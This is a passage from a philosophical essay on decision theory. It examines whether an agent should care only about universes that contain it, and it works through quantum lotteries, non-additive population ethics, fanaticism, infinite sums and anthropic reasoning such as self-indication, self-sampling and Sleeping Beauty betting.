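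Benya replied that a decision theory should not dictate what people value, so someone who really had these preferences should act on them. But he rejected them as a way to justify updating on one's observations. When one's choice affects whether one exists, the result depends on the value assigned to not existing, and he could find nothing in his idea of updating that corresponds to this value. He had also asked himself what he would want if he were a logical zombie, a person who never comes into existence, but could still influence the real world. He was sure that he would still care about it at least somewhat.

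Choosing a sensible value, a, for absence does not always help. In the 2100 button case, a adds 0.5a to both scores, so the agent still presses the button regardless of a's value. The value of a matters only when a policy changes the total weight of the universes that contain the agent. The agent can also go wrong by choosing a policy that makes it exist in good universes instead of bad ones, while that total stays the same.

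### Counting absence as zero or leaving it out

Naive updating avoids the zero-point problem because it averages only over the universes that contain the deciding observer. When policies change the total weight of the universes that contain the observer, leaving out the other universes is very different from giving them a value of zero.

In an imaginary lottery, a quantum event splits the future into two sets of branches with equal weight. The agent survives and receives a prize in the winning branches, but no longer exists after the draw in the losing ones. Staying out of the lottery is worth 100 and a winning branch is worth 110. A losing branch is still worth 20, because it contains other people and things the agent cares about.

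| How the agent treats the losing branches | Stay out | Enter |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them at their full value | 100 | 65 |
| Gives them a value of zero | 100 | 55 |
| Averages over the winning branches only | 100 | 110 |

Only averaging favours the lottery. If the winning branches made up 1% of the total weight instead of half, the score that counts absence as zero would fall from 55 to 1.1, but the average would still be 110. Averaging ignores how much the agent loses and how likely the loss is. An agent that assigns a value to absence would enter the even lottery only if that value were above 90, which is nearly as good as staying out.

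Philosophers have argued about whether the many-worlds interpretation requires people to average in this way. Peter J. Lewis argued in 2000 that it does, at least in the closely related "many minds" version, and counted this against the theory. David Lewis reached a similar conclusion in a 2001 lecture. The argument is that a person about to face a branching event should weigh what will happen to their successors, the later people who continue their life in the various branches, so a branch without a successor contributes nothing.

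In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, David Papineau (2003) replied that an agent can just as well weigh good and bad outcomes in every branch, whether or not a successor is there to experience them. Such an agent makes the same choices as someone who believes in a single world with ordinary chances, and stays out of the lottery. Papineau found no good reason to count only the branches with successors.

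One possible reason to ignore outcomes we won't experience is that only experiences matter. Papineau answers that a person can reasonably care whether their secret garden will flourish after they are gone, even if nobody will ever see it. And if a future is valuable because it contains my experiences, a future without them is worse by comparison. Decisions depend only on how values compare, so my absence counts as a loss. The same reasoning would apply in a single world with ordinary chances, where hardly anyone thinks we may ignore outcomes we won't experience.

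Peter J. Lewis gave a different reason, which is that a person who has successors in only some of the branches should rescale the probabilities of those branches to add up to 1. Papineau calls this "premature renormalization". In the lottery above, a winner can be certain of having won after the draw, but this does not justify being certain before it. The person choosing is then on a branch that leads to both outcomes, each with a weight of one half, and these are the weights that matter for the choice.

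Papineau's point about timing also applies to Benya's rules. The agent decides before the draw, so every later branch contains the moment of decision in its past. Naive updating on the agent's observations at that moment therefore removes no branches, and the agent stays out of the lottery. The calculation favours entering only if it averages over the people who will exist after the draw.

Papineau allows one exception. If branches existed only where a mind experienced them, there would be no losing branches to count. But he points out that in most versions of the theory branches do not depend on minds, and that Peter J. Lewis meant his argument to apply to those versions too.

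A more recent defence of averaging appears in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a preprint by Mark William O'Brien (2025). He distinguishes it from the zero rule by saying that branches without a successor are "not assigned a utility of zero; discarded altogether". He thinks "What should I expect?" can mean "What will happen?", in which case every branch counts, or "What will my successors experience, given that I have some?", in which case the branches without successors are irrelevant. He compares the second question to asking what kind of home I could give a child if I had one. My income in the branches where I have no child doesn't affect the answer.

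But someone deciding whether to have a child also has to consider how life would go without one. Similarly, an agent who knows that winners of the lottery do well knows something about what winning is like, but not whether to enter. O'Brien also applies averaging only to the value that people get from their own experience, and expressly sets aside concerns such as the grief of those they love. On his account, someone who cares about other people therefore still has reason to count the losing branches.

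O'Brien doesn't claim to have proved that averaging is correct. He thinks there may be no fact of the matter, because Deutsch and Wallace's theorem about rational choice starts from a list of possible rewards, and whether that list includes futures without the agent has to be decided beforehand. He may be right about the theorem, but that is no reason to leave such futures out.

David Lewis did not welcome the conclusion either. According to Papineau, he saw it as a reason to wish the theory were false, which is different from a reason to believe it is false. O'Brien reports that Papineau's reply to Lewis, *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004), objected that Lewis had changed the rule for weighing branches without a good reason.

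### Definitions that keep membership fixed

The lottery stops looking attractive if "contains me" means "contains me at some time". A universe is a complete history, and each losing branch belongs to a history in which the agent was alive until the draw, so all the branches count at full value whether or not the agent enters. Averaging and restricted concern then both give 100 for staying out and 65 for entering.

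The same change resolves the case of the button in 2100. You were alive in 2014 in all four universes, and Omega wakes you in all of them, so each contains you at some time. Restricted concern then gives the same scores as unrestricted concern, 499.5 for pressing and 500 for refusing, so you have no reason to press.

The problem is harder when Omega creates you only if it predicts that you will press. If it predicts that you will refuse, the universe never contains you, but you still need to assign a value to that outcome.

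The decision-procedure definition covers this case too. Omega has to predict your decision before deciding whether to create you, so something in the universe predicts your decision procedure whether or not Omega creates you. The universe therefore counts as containing you under both policies.

This holds more generally if an agent's policy can make a difference only where something runs or predicts its decision procedure. Suppose a universe contained the procedure or a prediction of it under one policy but not under another. Its history would then differ between the two policies, and something that had already run or predicted the procedure would have to cause the first difference. But the histories were identical until then, so that thing would be present in both, and the universe would count as containing the agent under both policies. On this definition, membership therefore cannot depend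 on the policy.

The argument fails if looser correlations also count as influence. Suppose a stranger in another universe, who reasons much as I do, must decide whether to fund a project that would later happen to create an exact copy of me. She doesn't run my decision procedure, and nobody there predicts its output. If my choosing generously makes her more likely to do the same, my policy affects whether her universe contains me, and I again have to decide how much a universe without me is worth.

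## What if value does not add up across universes?

The cancelling proof assumes that the value of the whole collection of universes is a weighted sum. If a good outcome in one universe can change how much an improvement in another is worth, an agent cannot ignore a universe just because the agent's policy has no effect there.

The assumption concerns only how an agent combines the values of different universes. Within each universe, the agent can care about average welfare or equality, and the proof still works as long as the agent multiplies each universe's value by its weight and adds up the results.

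### A bet with other universes in the background

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure gain of 36 and a bet that pays 100 if some unknown digit of π is even and nothing if it is odd. The agent thinks even and odd are equally likely. It values the whole collection of universes at the square root of the total simplicity-weighted good in it, so each extra unit of good adds less value than the one before.

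If the collection contains nothing else, the sure gain is worth √36 = 6 and the bet is worth ½ × √100 = 5, so the agent takes the sure gain. If the collection also contains universes that the agent cannot affect, with a total of 10,000, the sure gain gives √10,036, or about 100.18, and the bet gives ½ × √10,100 + ½ × √10,000, or about 100.25. The agent now bets, because the curve is nearly straight around 10,000 and the bet's average gain of 50 is more than 36. Any background total above about 8.6 reverses the choice.

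An agent with restricted concern leaves those universes out and takes the 36. An agent with unrestricted concern and the same curve bets.

I chose a digit of π because it is the same in every universe. If a coin decides the bet instead, and it lands heads in half the universes by weight, the agent knows that betting will bring the total to 50, so it bets with or without a background. Garrabrant touched on this difference in a comment on Benya's post. He said he might care more about complex universes if every universe exists than if only one does, picked at random, and he attributed this to risk aversion. He may have meant that a cautious agent discounts a prize that probably isn't real. If every universe is real, a prize in a low-weight universe adds a small but certain amount to the total.

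Some curves do not cause the problem. Let the value of a total T be 1 − e^(−T/50). The sure 36 is then worth about 0.51 and the bet about 0.43. A background of b multiplies the gap between them by e^(−b/50), which shrinks it but never reverses it. Straight lines and exponential curves like this one are the only smooth, increasing curves for which a fixed background never changes a choice between bets. The two kinds of concern can therefore agree without additivity, but only for a very particular attitude to risk.

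### Averages and inequality

Someone who cares about average welfare faces a similar problem even when no risk is involved. Suppose 10 people live in universes that contain the agent, with an average welfare of 5, and 90 live in other universes, and the average over all 100 is 8. Adding a person with welfare 6 to a universe that contains the agent raises the first average to about 5.09 but lowers the second to about 7.98. An agent who cares only about universes that contain them wants this person to exist, while an agent who cares about all universes does not.

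*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) shows that if the population unaffected by a choice is large enough and has average welfare c, ranking options by average welfare agrees with critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts c from the welfare of each person the choice affects and adds up the results. The two agree because, in a huge population, each person raises or lowers the average by an amount almost exactly proportional to how far their welfare is above or below c.

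Even a small unaffected population can change which option an averager picks. Suppose ten people have welfare 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or leave them alone and add 100 people with welfare 1.5. The first option gives an average of 2 and the second about 1.45, so an averager picks the first. With five more people at welfare 0, whom neither option affects, the averages become 20/15 = 1.33 and 160/115 = 1.39, so the averager picks the second.

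Our universe already contains a very large population that our choices do not affect. Tarsney and Thomas suppose that only mammals count, that 100 billion have been alive at any time in the last 66 million years, and that a tenth of them die and are replaced each year. That gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. Someone who values average welfare and cares only about universes that contain them therefore acts much like someone who adds up each life's welfare minus a critical level, which is the average welfare in those universes. If they care about all universes instead, the critical level is the average over all universes. When both background populations are large, the two views disagree about adding a life only if its welfare lies between the two averages.

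Nobody knows what those averages are. Tarsney and Thomas think the average may be slightly below zero if the background is mostly small wild animals with short lives, but could be almost anything if it is mostly advanced alien civilisations.

The size of the unaffected background population also affects how much is at stake. In their illustration, one option adds 10¹⁷ future people with welfare 2, and the other raises the welfare of 10¹⁰ present people from 1 to 1.5. If nobody else exists, the first option improves average welfare about twice as much as the second. If there are also 10¹³ unaffected individuals at welfare 0, it improves the average about 4,000 times as much, and if there are 10²⁰, about 40 million times as much.

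For someone who cares about equality, the whole distribution of welfare in the background population can matter, not just the average. One view that Tarsney and Thomas consider takes total welfare and subtracts a penalty for inequality. Suppose the penalty is a quarter of the average welfare gap between two people, multiplied by the number of people. If a huge unaffected population lives at welfare 8, each unit of welfare then counts as 1.5 for someone below 8 and 0.5 for someone above. Raising one person from 6 to 7 is worth 1.5, while raising another from 9 to 11 is worth only 1. If the unaffected population lives at 12 instead, both people are below it, so the first improvement is still worth 1.5 but the second is worth 3. So which person the agent should help depends on how well people live in universes it cannot affect.

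Rank-based views can give even stranger results. Suppose we multiply the welfare of the worst-off person by 0.9, that of the next by 0.81, and so on, then add the results. Adding someone at welfare 99 makes things better if 43 people already live at welfare 100, but worse if 44 do. On this view, adding even an arbitrarily good life can make things worse when enough slightly better lives already exist. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it "seems crazy to us".

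### Copies and variety

Additivity also fails if repeating a good thing in another universe is worth less than producing a new one. Garrabrant imagined a rebuttal to his idea of counting program tapes equally that compares two collections. The first has a million copies of the same good thing and a million different bad things. The second has a million copies of the same bad thing and a million different good things, and the second seems better. If every copy counts in full, both score zero. If n copies of a thing count as √n, the first scores 1,000 − 1,000,000 = −999,000 and the second scores +999,000.

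Garrabrant suspected that this intuition applies only within a single universe, and the claim that the two kinds of concern agree depends on his being right. Suppose a composer can write piece P, worth 10, or piece Q, worth 8, and somebody in a universe without the composer has written P. If a second P adds nothing, a composer with unrestricted concern should write Q, while one with restricted concern should write P, because they don't count the other universe.

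Suppose a composer who values variety across all universes can write either piece P or another piece. If every possible universe exists, somebody has already written both, along with everything else anyone could write, so nothing the composer writes adds variety. Caring only about universes that contain the composer does not help much, because there are infinitely many of them, and in some of them another person has written P.

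Garrabrant limits the intuition to a single universe because separate universes do not communicate. This is plausible, since two different pieces of music in one world are better than two copies partly because someone can hear both, and nobody can hear music from two universes. But the same is true of two galaxies too far apart ever to exchange signals. If communication is what matters, copies in those galaxies should also count in full. Someone who finds that hard to accept may value variety for its own sake, and then it is unclear why the boundary of a universe should matter.

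### The Egyptology objection

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit objected to the view that we should maximise the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and Parfit thought research in Egyptology could not be relevant to the decision.

The objection supports additivity rather than restricted concern. It seems even stronger when the distant lives are in another universe, but restricting concern to one's own universe doesn't avoid it, because the Egyptians lived in the couple's universe and an averager would still have to ask about them. If value is additive, the choice between restricted and unrestricted concern makes no difference here.

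An averager can reply that Egyptology hardly matters in practice. If scholars found that 100 million ancient Egyptians each had one more unit of welfare than we thought, the average over 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals would rise by only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This answers the practical worry but not Parfit's. Facts about the mammals would still be relevant, even though they are no more connected to the couple's child than facts about the Egyptians are.

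The averager could instead count only the people who might exist in the agent's causal future, the region its actions could physically affect. Tarsney and Thomas call this a causal domain restriction and take the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They object that it gives up one of the main attractions of caring about consequences, which is that an act makes the world better. It is harder to see why I should improve my own causal future if that makes the world as a whole worse.

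They also show that the restriction can bring two people with the same values into conflict. Anna and Ben each want the highest average welfare in their own causal future. Anna acts first, and can create either one person with welfare 0 who dies before Ben acts, or one with welfare −1 who lives alongside whomever Ben creates. Ben can then create either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6.

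If Anna creates the person with welfare 0, Ben no longer counts that person, so he creates the single person with welfare 6. The average by Anna's count is then 3. If she creates the person with welfare −1, Ben has to count them, so he creates the three people because an average of 3.5 beats 2.5. Anna prefers 3.5 to 3, so she creates the person with welfare −1. Both would have preferred the person with welfare 0 followed by the three people to this outcome, since the average would be 3.75 by Anna's count and 5 by Ben's.

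Two people who average welfare, and who each care only about universes that contain themselves, can have the same kind of conflict, because a universe that contains one may not contain the other. If they added up welfare instead, each would ignore only constant terms, and this particular conflict would disappear.

Tarsney and Thomas add that the restriction may achieve little, because even an agent's causal future contains a large background population. For example, most of our choices barely affect the number of wild animals at each level of welfare over the next century.

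### Not knowing what the background is

So far the agent has known how much good the other universes contain. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, studied an agent that does not know. He assumes that the agent's own results and the background add up, but he requires the agent only to respect stochastic dominance, not to maximise expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every possible total, it gives at least as good a chance of exceeding that total, and for some totals a better chance.

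The bet on π does not dominate the sure 36 when there is no background, because it has a 50% chance of yielding nothing. Now suppose the background is uncertain. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the probability that it is more than x away from zero is e^(−x/100).

| Total to exceed | Chance with the sure 36 | Chance with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| −200 | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| 0 | 65.1% | 65.8% |
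| 100 | 26.4% | 34.2% |
| 300 | 3.6% | 4.6% |

The bet has the better chance in every row, and also for every total between and beyond those shown. An agent that respects dominance must therefore bet, however cautious it is. For a background of this shape, the bet dominates if we replace the 100 in the formula with any number above about 85.

Tarsney proves that enough background uncertainty can have this effect whenever one option has a higher expected value than another, but that more is needed when the higher value depends on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of ten million has ten times the expected value of a sure gain of 1. With a background of the same shape, the gamble dominates only if the spread is about a million instead of 100. Tarsney sees this as an advantage because it lets us turn down extreme gambles while still following expected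 value in ordinary cases.

For any definite background, the agent with the exponential curve prefers the sure 36, so it knows it would choose that if it learned the true figure. But as long as it does not know the figure, dominance requires it to bet. Its expected values do not rank the two options, because with the background in the table both are minus infinity.

In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson used these two difficulties to defend fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than even a minuscule chance of some much larger good. He argued that people who reject this view face one of two problems. Their judgement of a long shot may depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, as the square-root agent's choice depends on other universes. Or they may have to take the long shot while knowing that they would turn it down once they learned about some distant civilisation,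 no matter what they learned.

Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2024) that the general principles behind such arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism. The St Petersburg game shows how this can happen. A ticket pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its expected value is infinite. Any amount the ticket actually pays is finite, so once you learn the result, you would rather have a fresh ticket minus a fee of 1. But before you learn the result, a fresh ticket minus the fee is worse than the ticket you have. A fanatic therefore also makes choices that he knows he would reverse whatever he learned. Wilkinson has since defended his premises against this objection in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Until that dispute is settled, the conflict between what an agent prefers now and what it would prefer after learning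 more counts against both sides.

An agent with unrestricted concern has more universes to be unsure about than an agent with restricted concern. If these extra universes add enough uncertainty, dominance may force the first agent to take a bet that the second can still decline. They may add little uncertainty if they have little weight or the agent knows roughly what they contain.

Tarsney also assumes that the background is independent of the agent's choice and of how its gamble turns out. This assumption could easily fail in a collection of universes. If people in other universes bet on the same digit of π, the background is high when the agent wins and low when it loses, which makes the bet riskier.

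An agent may have reason to maximise expected value even if it cares about no other universe. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer to do so consistently when they consider a long series of moral decisions. Suppose the agent faces 100 bets like the one above, each on an unrelated digit. Taking the sure gain every time gives 3,600. Betting every time gives 5,000 on average and has a more than 99% chance of giving over 3,600. On this argument, the agent with restricted concern should usually bet too, and the disagreement over a single bet disappears. The argument is weaker if the agent faces one gamble so large that the rest of the series cannot make up for a loss.

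### Sums that have no limit

The proof also requires the excluded sum to be finite, and simplicity weights do not guarantee this. Suppose that for each whole number k there is a universe with 2ᵏ happy people. Its program takes a fixed number of bits plus roughly 2 log₂ k bits to specify k. The weight therefore shrinks about as fast as 1/k², while the number of people doubles each time k goes up by one. Ignoring the constant factor from the fixed bits, the universe with k = 10 contributes about 10 to the sum, the one with k = 20 about 2,600, and the one with k = 100 about 10²⁶.

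The sum is infinite. If there are also universes with 2ᵏ miserable people, the agent has to subtract one infinite sum from another, and the result is undefined. Averaging doesn't help, because the weighted number of people is also infinite.

Restricted concern does not solve this if value adds up within a universe, even though the agent does not live in any of these universes. A program for a universe that does contain the agent can also run one of the others as a separate region that the agent never sees. The result is a single universe that contains the agent. Its program is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the two original programs together, so its weight is at least a fixed fraction of their weights multiplied. These combined universes therefore contribute at least a fixed multiple of the sum that has no limit, so the restricted sum has no limit either.

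Even if two unconnected regions count as two universes, there are still universes with our laws that contain an agent exactly like us and enough extra space for another 2ᵏ people, all physically connected to the agent.

### Putting a limit on value

One remedy, which Garrabrant favours, is to use a bounded utility function, so that there is a limit on how good or bad things can be. If every universe has a value between −1 and 1, both the unrestricted and the restricted scores are finite, and the proof works again.

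The drawback is that an extra life counts for little in a universe that already contains many. If n happy people give a universe a value of 1 − 2^(−n/10,000,000,000), then 10 billion people give it 0.5, 20 billion give it 0.75 and 100 billion give it about 0.999. An extra life in a universe of 100 billion counts about a thousandth as much as one in an almost empty universe. The Egyptology objection therefore applies again within each universe, but equally to both kinds of concern.

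The limit has to apply to each universe separately, not to the grand total. If the agent values a grand total of T at T/(T + 100), its choice still depends on the background, as it does with the square root. With no background, the sure 36 is worth about 0.265 and the bet 0.25. With a background of 10,000, the bet is worth slightly more than the sure 36, at 0.990148 compared with 0.990134.

In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi instead divides his care among many different weightings of worlds and moments, and limits each one's contribution to its share. A weighting that covers all of space and gets 2%, for example, would stay at 2% even if there turned out to be 100 times as many stars as he thought. He gives existing religions a share of about 1 in 10,000, and the promise of an infinite reward in heaven cannot increase it, so Pascal's wager does not work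 on him.

This keeps the sums finite, but it lets places he can't reach affect his choices. Suppose he can either fill 1% of space with joy, which is worth 1% × 2% = 0.0002, or do something worth 0.0001 under another weighting. He should choose the first. If astronomers then discover 100 times as many stars, all out of reach, the same project fills only 0.01% of space and is worth 0.000002, so he should switch to the second. Matolcsi accepts this kind of result. He says he would give up on that 2% and look for meaning in the other weightings if he learned that he and those who decide as he does could never control an appreciable share of space and time.

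He also admits that his view partly resembles caring about averages, but it does not lead him to favour a small, happy population on Earth. Most of his weightings count empty regions, so leaving space alone means leaving most of the value unrealised. Because some of his care goes to Earth in particular, he would still turn down a one-in-a-million chance of conquering the universe in favour of a future in which life survives here but never expands.

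### Comparing differences

An agent can also avoid the infinite total by never calculating it. To compare policies π and ρ, it works out

Difference(π, ρ) = Σ w(u) × (V(u, π) − V(u, ρ)), summed over every universe u.

A universe that the agent cannot affect contributes exactly zero to the difference in value between two actions, and any number of zeros add up to zero. So the two kinds of concern agree even if the values of the excluded universes do not have a finite sum, as long as value adds up across universes and each universe has a finite value.

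The method fails when the differences themselves have no limit. In some universes, a being will create 2ᵏ happy people if the agent raises its left hand, and, as before, specifying k takes about 2 log₂ k bits. The differences between raising the hand and not raising it then grow without limit. Other beings will create as many people if the agent keeps its hand down, so the answer depends on the order in which we add the positive and negative terms. Caring only about universes that contain the agent makes no difference, because all these universes contain it.

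A single universe of infinite value also causes a problem. If it contains infinitely many happy people under both policies, the difference in value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. We could instead compare the policies person by person or place by place and count only the differences. But matching people is hard if the choice of policy affects who is born, and matching places can be hard if it affects the shape of space.

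### Counting only what one can affect

Bostrom's causal approach reaches a similar result by counting only what the agent can influence. This gives the same ranking as comparing differences when value is additive and the agent's influence is finite, but it brings back the conflict between Anna and Ben when value is not additive.

It also leaves out more than restricted concern does if influence must be causal. In the counterfactual mugging, nothing the agent does after the coin lands tails can cause anything in the heads universe, so the agent ignores the $10,000 and refuses to pay. Tarsney and Thomas also assume causal decision theory when they treat distant populations as background, and they leave open what would change if correlations counted.

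In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), Bostrom objected that we cannot be certain our influence is finite. If there is any chance that an act has infinite effects, its expected value is infinite or undefined, so the restriction does not remove the problem. Tarsney points out that two options that each offer some chance of an infinite good come out equal, even if one offers a 99% chance and the other 1%. He adds, citing Bostrom, that an option with some chance of an infinite good and some chance of an infinite harm cannot be compared with any other.

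Restricted concern helps avoid infinities only in a narrow range of cases. Suppose an agent limits the value of every universe that contains it, but thinks there is no limit to how good the others could be. It can then rank its policies by their restricted scores, even though every policy has an infinite unrestricted score. Comparing differences would give the same ranking while letting the agent keep caring about the other universes. If value is not additive, restricted concern at least spares the agent from estimating welfare in universes it will never observe, but it may lead to different choices than caring about all universes would.

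## Is caring about universes that contain me the same as believing I am in one?

I know that I exist, so I can rule out every universe that does not contain me. Almost everyone would accept this, whereas not caring about those universes sounds like an unusual preference. Yet the belief and the preference have the same effect on the calculations.

In the earlier example, universes A and B contain the agent and C, which has a weight of 1/4, does not. An agent that rules out C as impossible rescales the other two weights to add up to 1. An agent that ignores C as unimportant keeps the original weights and assigns zero value to whatever happens in C. The two agents rank all policies the same way, because rescaling does not change the order, unless their choice of policy can change the total weight of the universes that contain them.

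### Impossible or unimportant?

Suppose only one universe is real, and each universe's weight is the chance that it is the real one. If asked whether C might be real, the first agent says no. The second agent, if it has left its weights unchanged, has to say there is a one in four chance. But C does not contain the agent, so it would be saying there is a one in four chance that it does not exist. It therefore needs the first agent's belief too, and once it has that belief, not caring about C makes no further difference.

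If all three universes are real, the agent's existence is no evidence against C and shows only that the agent does not live there. The agent can know this and still care about C a great deal. Garrabrant does not think he lives in the Game of Life world, but he hopes its creatures survive.

The two agents can also disagree about evidence. Suppose two theories of how planets form are equally plausible. Under the first, nearly every universe contains the agent, and under the second, only one in a million does. An agent that updates on its existence concludes that the first theory is about a million times as likely as the second. An agent that ignores universes without itself also plans almost entirely for the first theory, because the universes it cares about have a total weight of about 1/2 under that theory and 1/2,000,000 under the second. But it does not have to conclude that its existence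 supports the first theory.

If astronomers then prove the second theory, the believer has to admit that something very unlikely has happened. The other agent might say only that it now has different universes to plan for. Matolcsi treats surprise as ending up in a situation one had not planned for, so both agents would be equally surprised. Someone who thinks surprise involves having believed something false will see a difference between them.

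### Does it matter how many of me there are?

So far, the agent has asked only whether a universe contains it. Philosophers have also proposed rules that depend on how many observers a universe contains. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) defines the two best known.

- Under the self-sampling assumption, I start with the ordinary probability of each universe I could be in. I then reason as if somebody had picked me at random from the observers who actually exist there and belong to my reference class, the group I count as relevantly similar to me.
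- Under the self-indication assumption, I reason as if somebody had picked me at random from all the observers who might exist, given what I know.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) treats self-indication and self-sampling as rules for changing the weight of a universe. Suppose a universe has n observers, k of whom have exactly my observations. Self-indication multiplies the universe's weight by k. Self-sampling multiplies it by k/n if the reference class includes every observer. A minimal version of self-sampling includes only observers with my observations, so it multiplies the weight by 1 if k is at least 1 and by 0 if k is 0.

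The following table applies the three rules to universes that start with equal weights.

| Universe | Observers like me (k) | All observers (n) | Self-indication | Self-sampling, all observers | Minimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 10 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| E | 2 | 100 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| F | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules exclude F, but they differ on D and E. On the present-observations definition, restricted concern corresponds to the minimal rule, which leaves the relative weights of D and E unchanged.

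Nick Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher example is the main argument against self-indication. Physicists have two equally plausible theories, one in which the universe contains a trillion trillion observers and one in which it contains a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts self-indication tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times as likely.

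A reader of Dai's post *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* thought this was a poor example to use against the rule, because the known universe has kept getting bigger and someone who always bet on a bigger universe would have done very well. Another reader pointed out that the Steady State theory was rejected in favor of the Big Bang theory, even though it implied a larger universe.

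A universe with more observers is more likely to contain me, so the minimal rule may not avoid the philosopher's conclusion, even though it ignores numbers. Suppose each observer has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of having exactly my memories.

| Observers in the universe | Chance that it contains me | Average number of me |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | about 1 in a million | 0.000001 |
| 1 million | about 1 in a thousand | 0.001 |
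| 1 billion | about 63% | 1 |
| 1 trillion | almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 quadrillion | almost 100% | 1,000,000 |

The minimal rule uses the second column and self-indication uses the third. The two are almost the same in small universes. *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* argues more generally that where nobody has a duplicate, updating on one's existence is ordinary updating on evidence and agrees with self-indication. The rules differ only when universes are large enough to contain several copies of me.

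A lifetime of memories is so detailed that even a trillion trillion trillion people might not include a duplicate of me. If so, an agent with restricted concern also acts as if the second theory were about a trillion times as likely. An agent with unrestricted concern does too, because its policy makes a difference only in universes that contain it. Neither agent has to believe that large universes are more likely to be real.

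Self-indication also fails on an endless list of theories in which each is half as likely as the one before but has a trillion times as many observers. It gives each theory 500 billion times the weight of the one before, so the weights add up to infinity and can't be turned into usable probabilities. The minimal rule avoids this problem because it never multiplies a weight by more than 1, so its total stays finite.

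### A ticket that pays on tails

Armstrong considers a case, originally from Bostrom, in which the agent exists whatever happens. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most they should pay?

Both universes contain someone with the agent's observations, so restricted concern includes both and leaves their weights at 1/2 each. The answer depends on how the agent values the two copies' winnings. The copies are identical and face the same choice, so they will either both buy a ticket or both refuse.

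If the ticket costs x, an agent that adds up the copies' winnings gives buying the score

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive if x is below 2/3. An agent that averages over the copies gives it the score

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

which is positive if x is below 1/2.

These are also the probabilities of tails under the two assumptions. Self-indication gives tails a probability of 2/3, because two of the three possible people exist on tails, and self-sampling gives it 1/2. The agent that sums therefore bets as if it believed self-indication, and the agent that averages bets as if it believed self-sampling. But neither needs a view about how likely it is to be one copy or another, because Armstrong's method uses only the coin's ordinary probability, the agent's values and the fact that the copies choose alike.

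In the related Sleeping Beauty problem, a woman goes to sleep on Sunday and a coin is tossed. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if tails, with her memory of the first waking erased before the second. On Sunday, she can decide how her later selves should bet. In Armstrong's case, nobody exists before the toss, so no one can make such a plan. He argues that this should not matter, because how a decision problem came about is irrelevant if the choices, probabilities and results are the same. If someone offered to sell you back your memories of life before the experiment, just long enough to decide about the ticket, you should not pay.

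Armstrong's anthropic decision theory also covers agents that are not identical. They look for a "self-confirming linking", a restriction on their joint decisions that comes true if they all believe it. For two identical agents, "we will make the same choice" is self-confirming, while "we will make opposite choices" is not.

Suppose each copy in the ticket case also has an independent 50% chance of liking the ticket's colour, and a copy that likes it values the ticket 0.05 more. The copies can then no longer assume they will always choose alike, but they can believe they will do so whenever the price is below 2/3 or above 2/3 + 0.05, and this belief is self-fulfilling.

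The most the averaging agent should pay depends on how many other people exist. If it also averages over m others, the maximum is 2(1 + m)/(4 + 3m), which is 1/2 when m is 0, about 0.65 when m is 10, and approaches 2/3 as m grows. Armstrong compares this with a well-known problem for self-sampling, where enlarging the reference class changes the probabilities.

An agent that averages can therefore pay different prices under the two kinds of concern. If an unknown digit of π replaces the coin, the agent pays up to 1/2 when it averages only over its own otherwise empty universe, and up to nearly 2/3 when the average also includes a huge population in other universes.

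### Counting the copies twice

An agent can take account of the two copies on tails in its beliefs or in its values. If it does both, it counts them twice. It first raises the probability of tails to 2/3 because there are more copies on tails, then adds up both copies' winnings. Buying a ticket now scores

⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × 2(1 − x) = 4/3 − 5x/3,

so it pays up to 4/5.

| Probability of tails | Winnings counted on tails | Highest price |
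|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | One copy's, or the average | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | Both copies' | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | Own only | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | Both copies' | 4/5 |

The two middle agents hold different beliefs but always pay the same, so their bets do not show which assumption they accept. The agent in the last row will buy a ticket for 0.75. By the coin's original odds, its copies together lose 0.125 on average, since the single copy on heads loses 0.75 and the two copies on tails gain 0.25 each.

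A bookmaker can use this to guarantee a profit. DiGiovanni describes a version of an argument by the philosopher Rachael Briggs (2010), given here in whole dollars. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, for an average gain of $1.50. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she updates to a 2/3 probability of tails and counts the winnings from both tails wakings, she values the second bet at −19/3 + 2/3 × 12, or about $1.67, so she accepts it. She then loses $2 overall whether the coin lands heads (17 − 19) or tails (−14 + 12).

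Double counting can occur even when both universes contain the same number of people. In an example from Paul Christiano, you start out 50% sure of some mathematical statement. You then check it with a calculator that is wrong 1% of the time, and get the answer "true". You can now take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. If you are 99% sure, this is a terrible bet.

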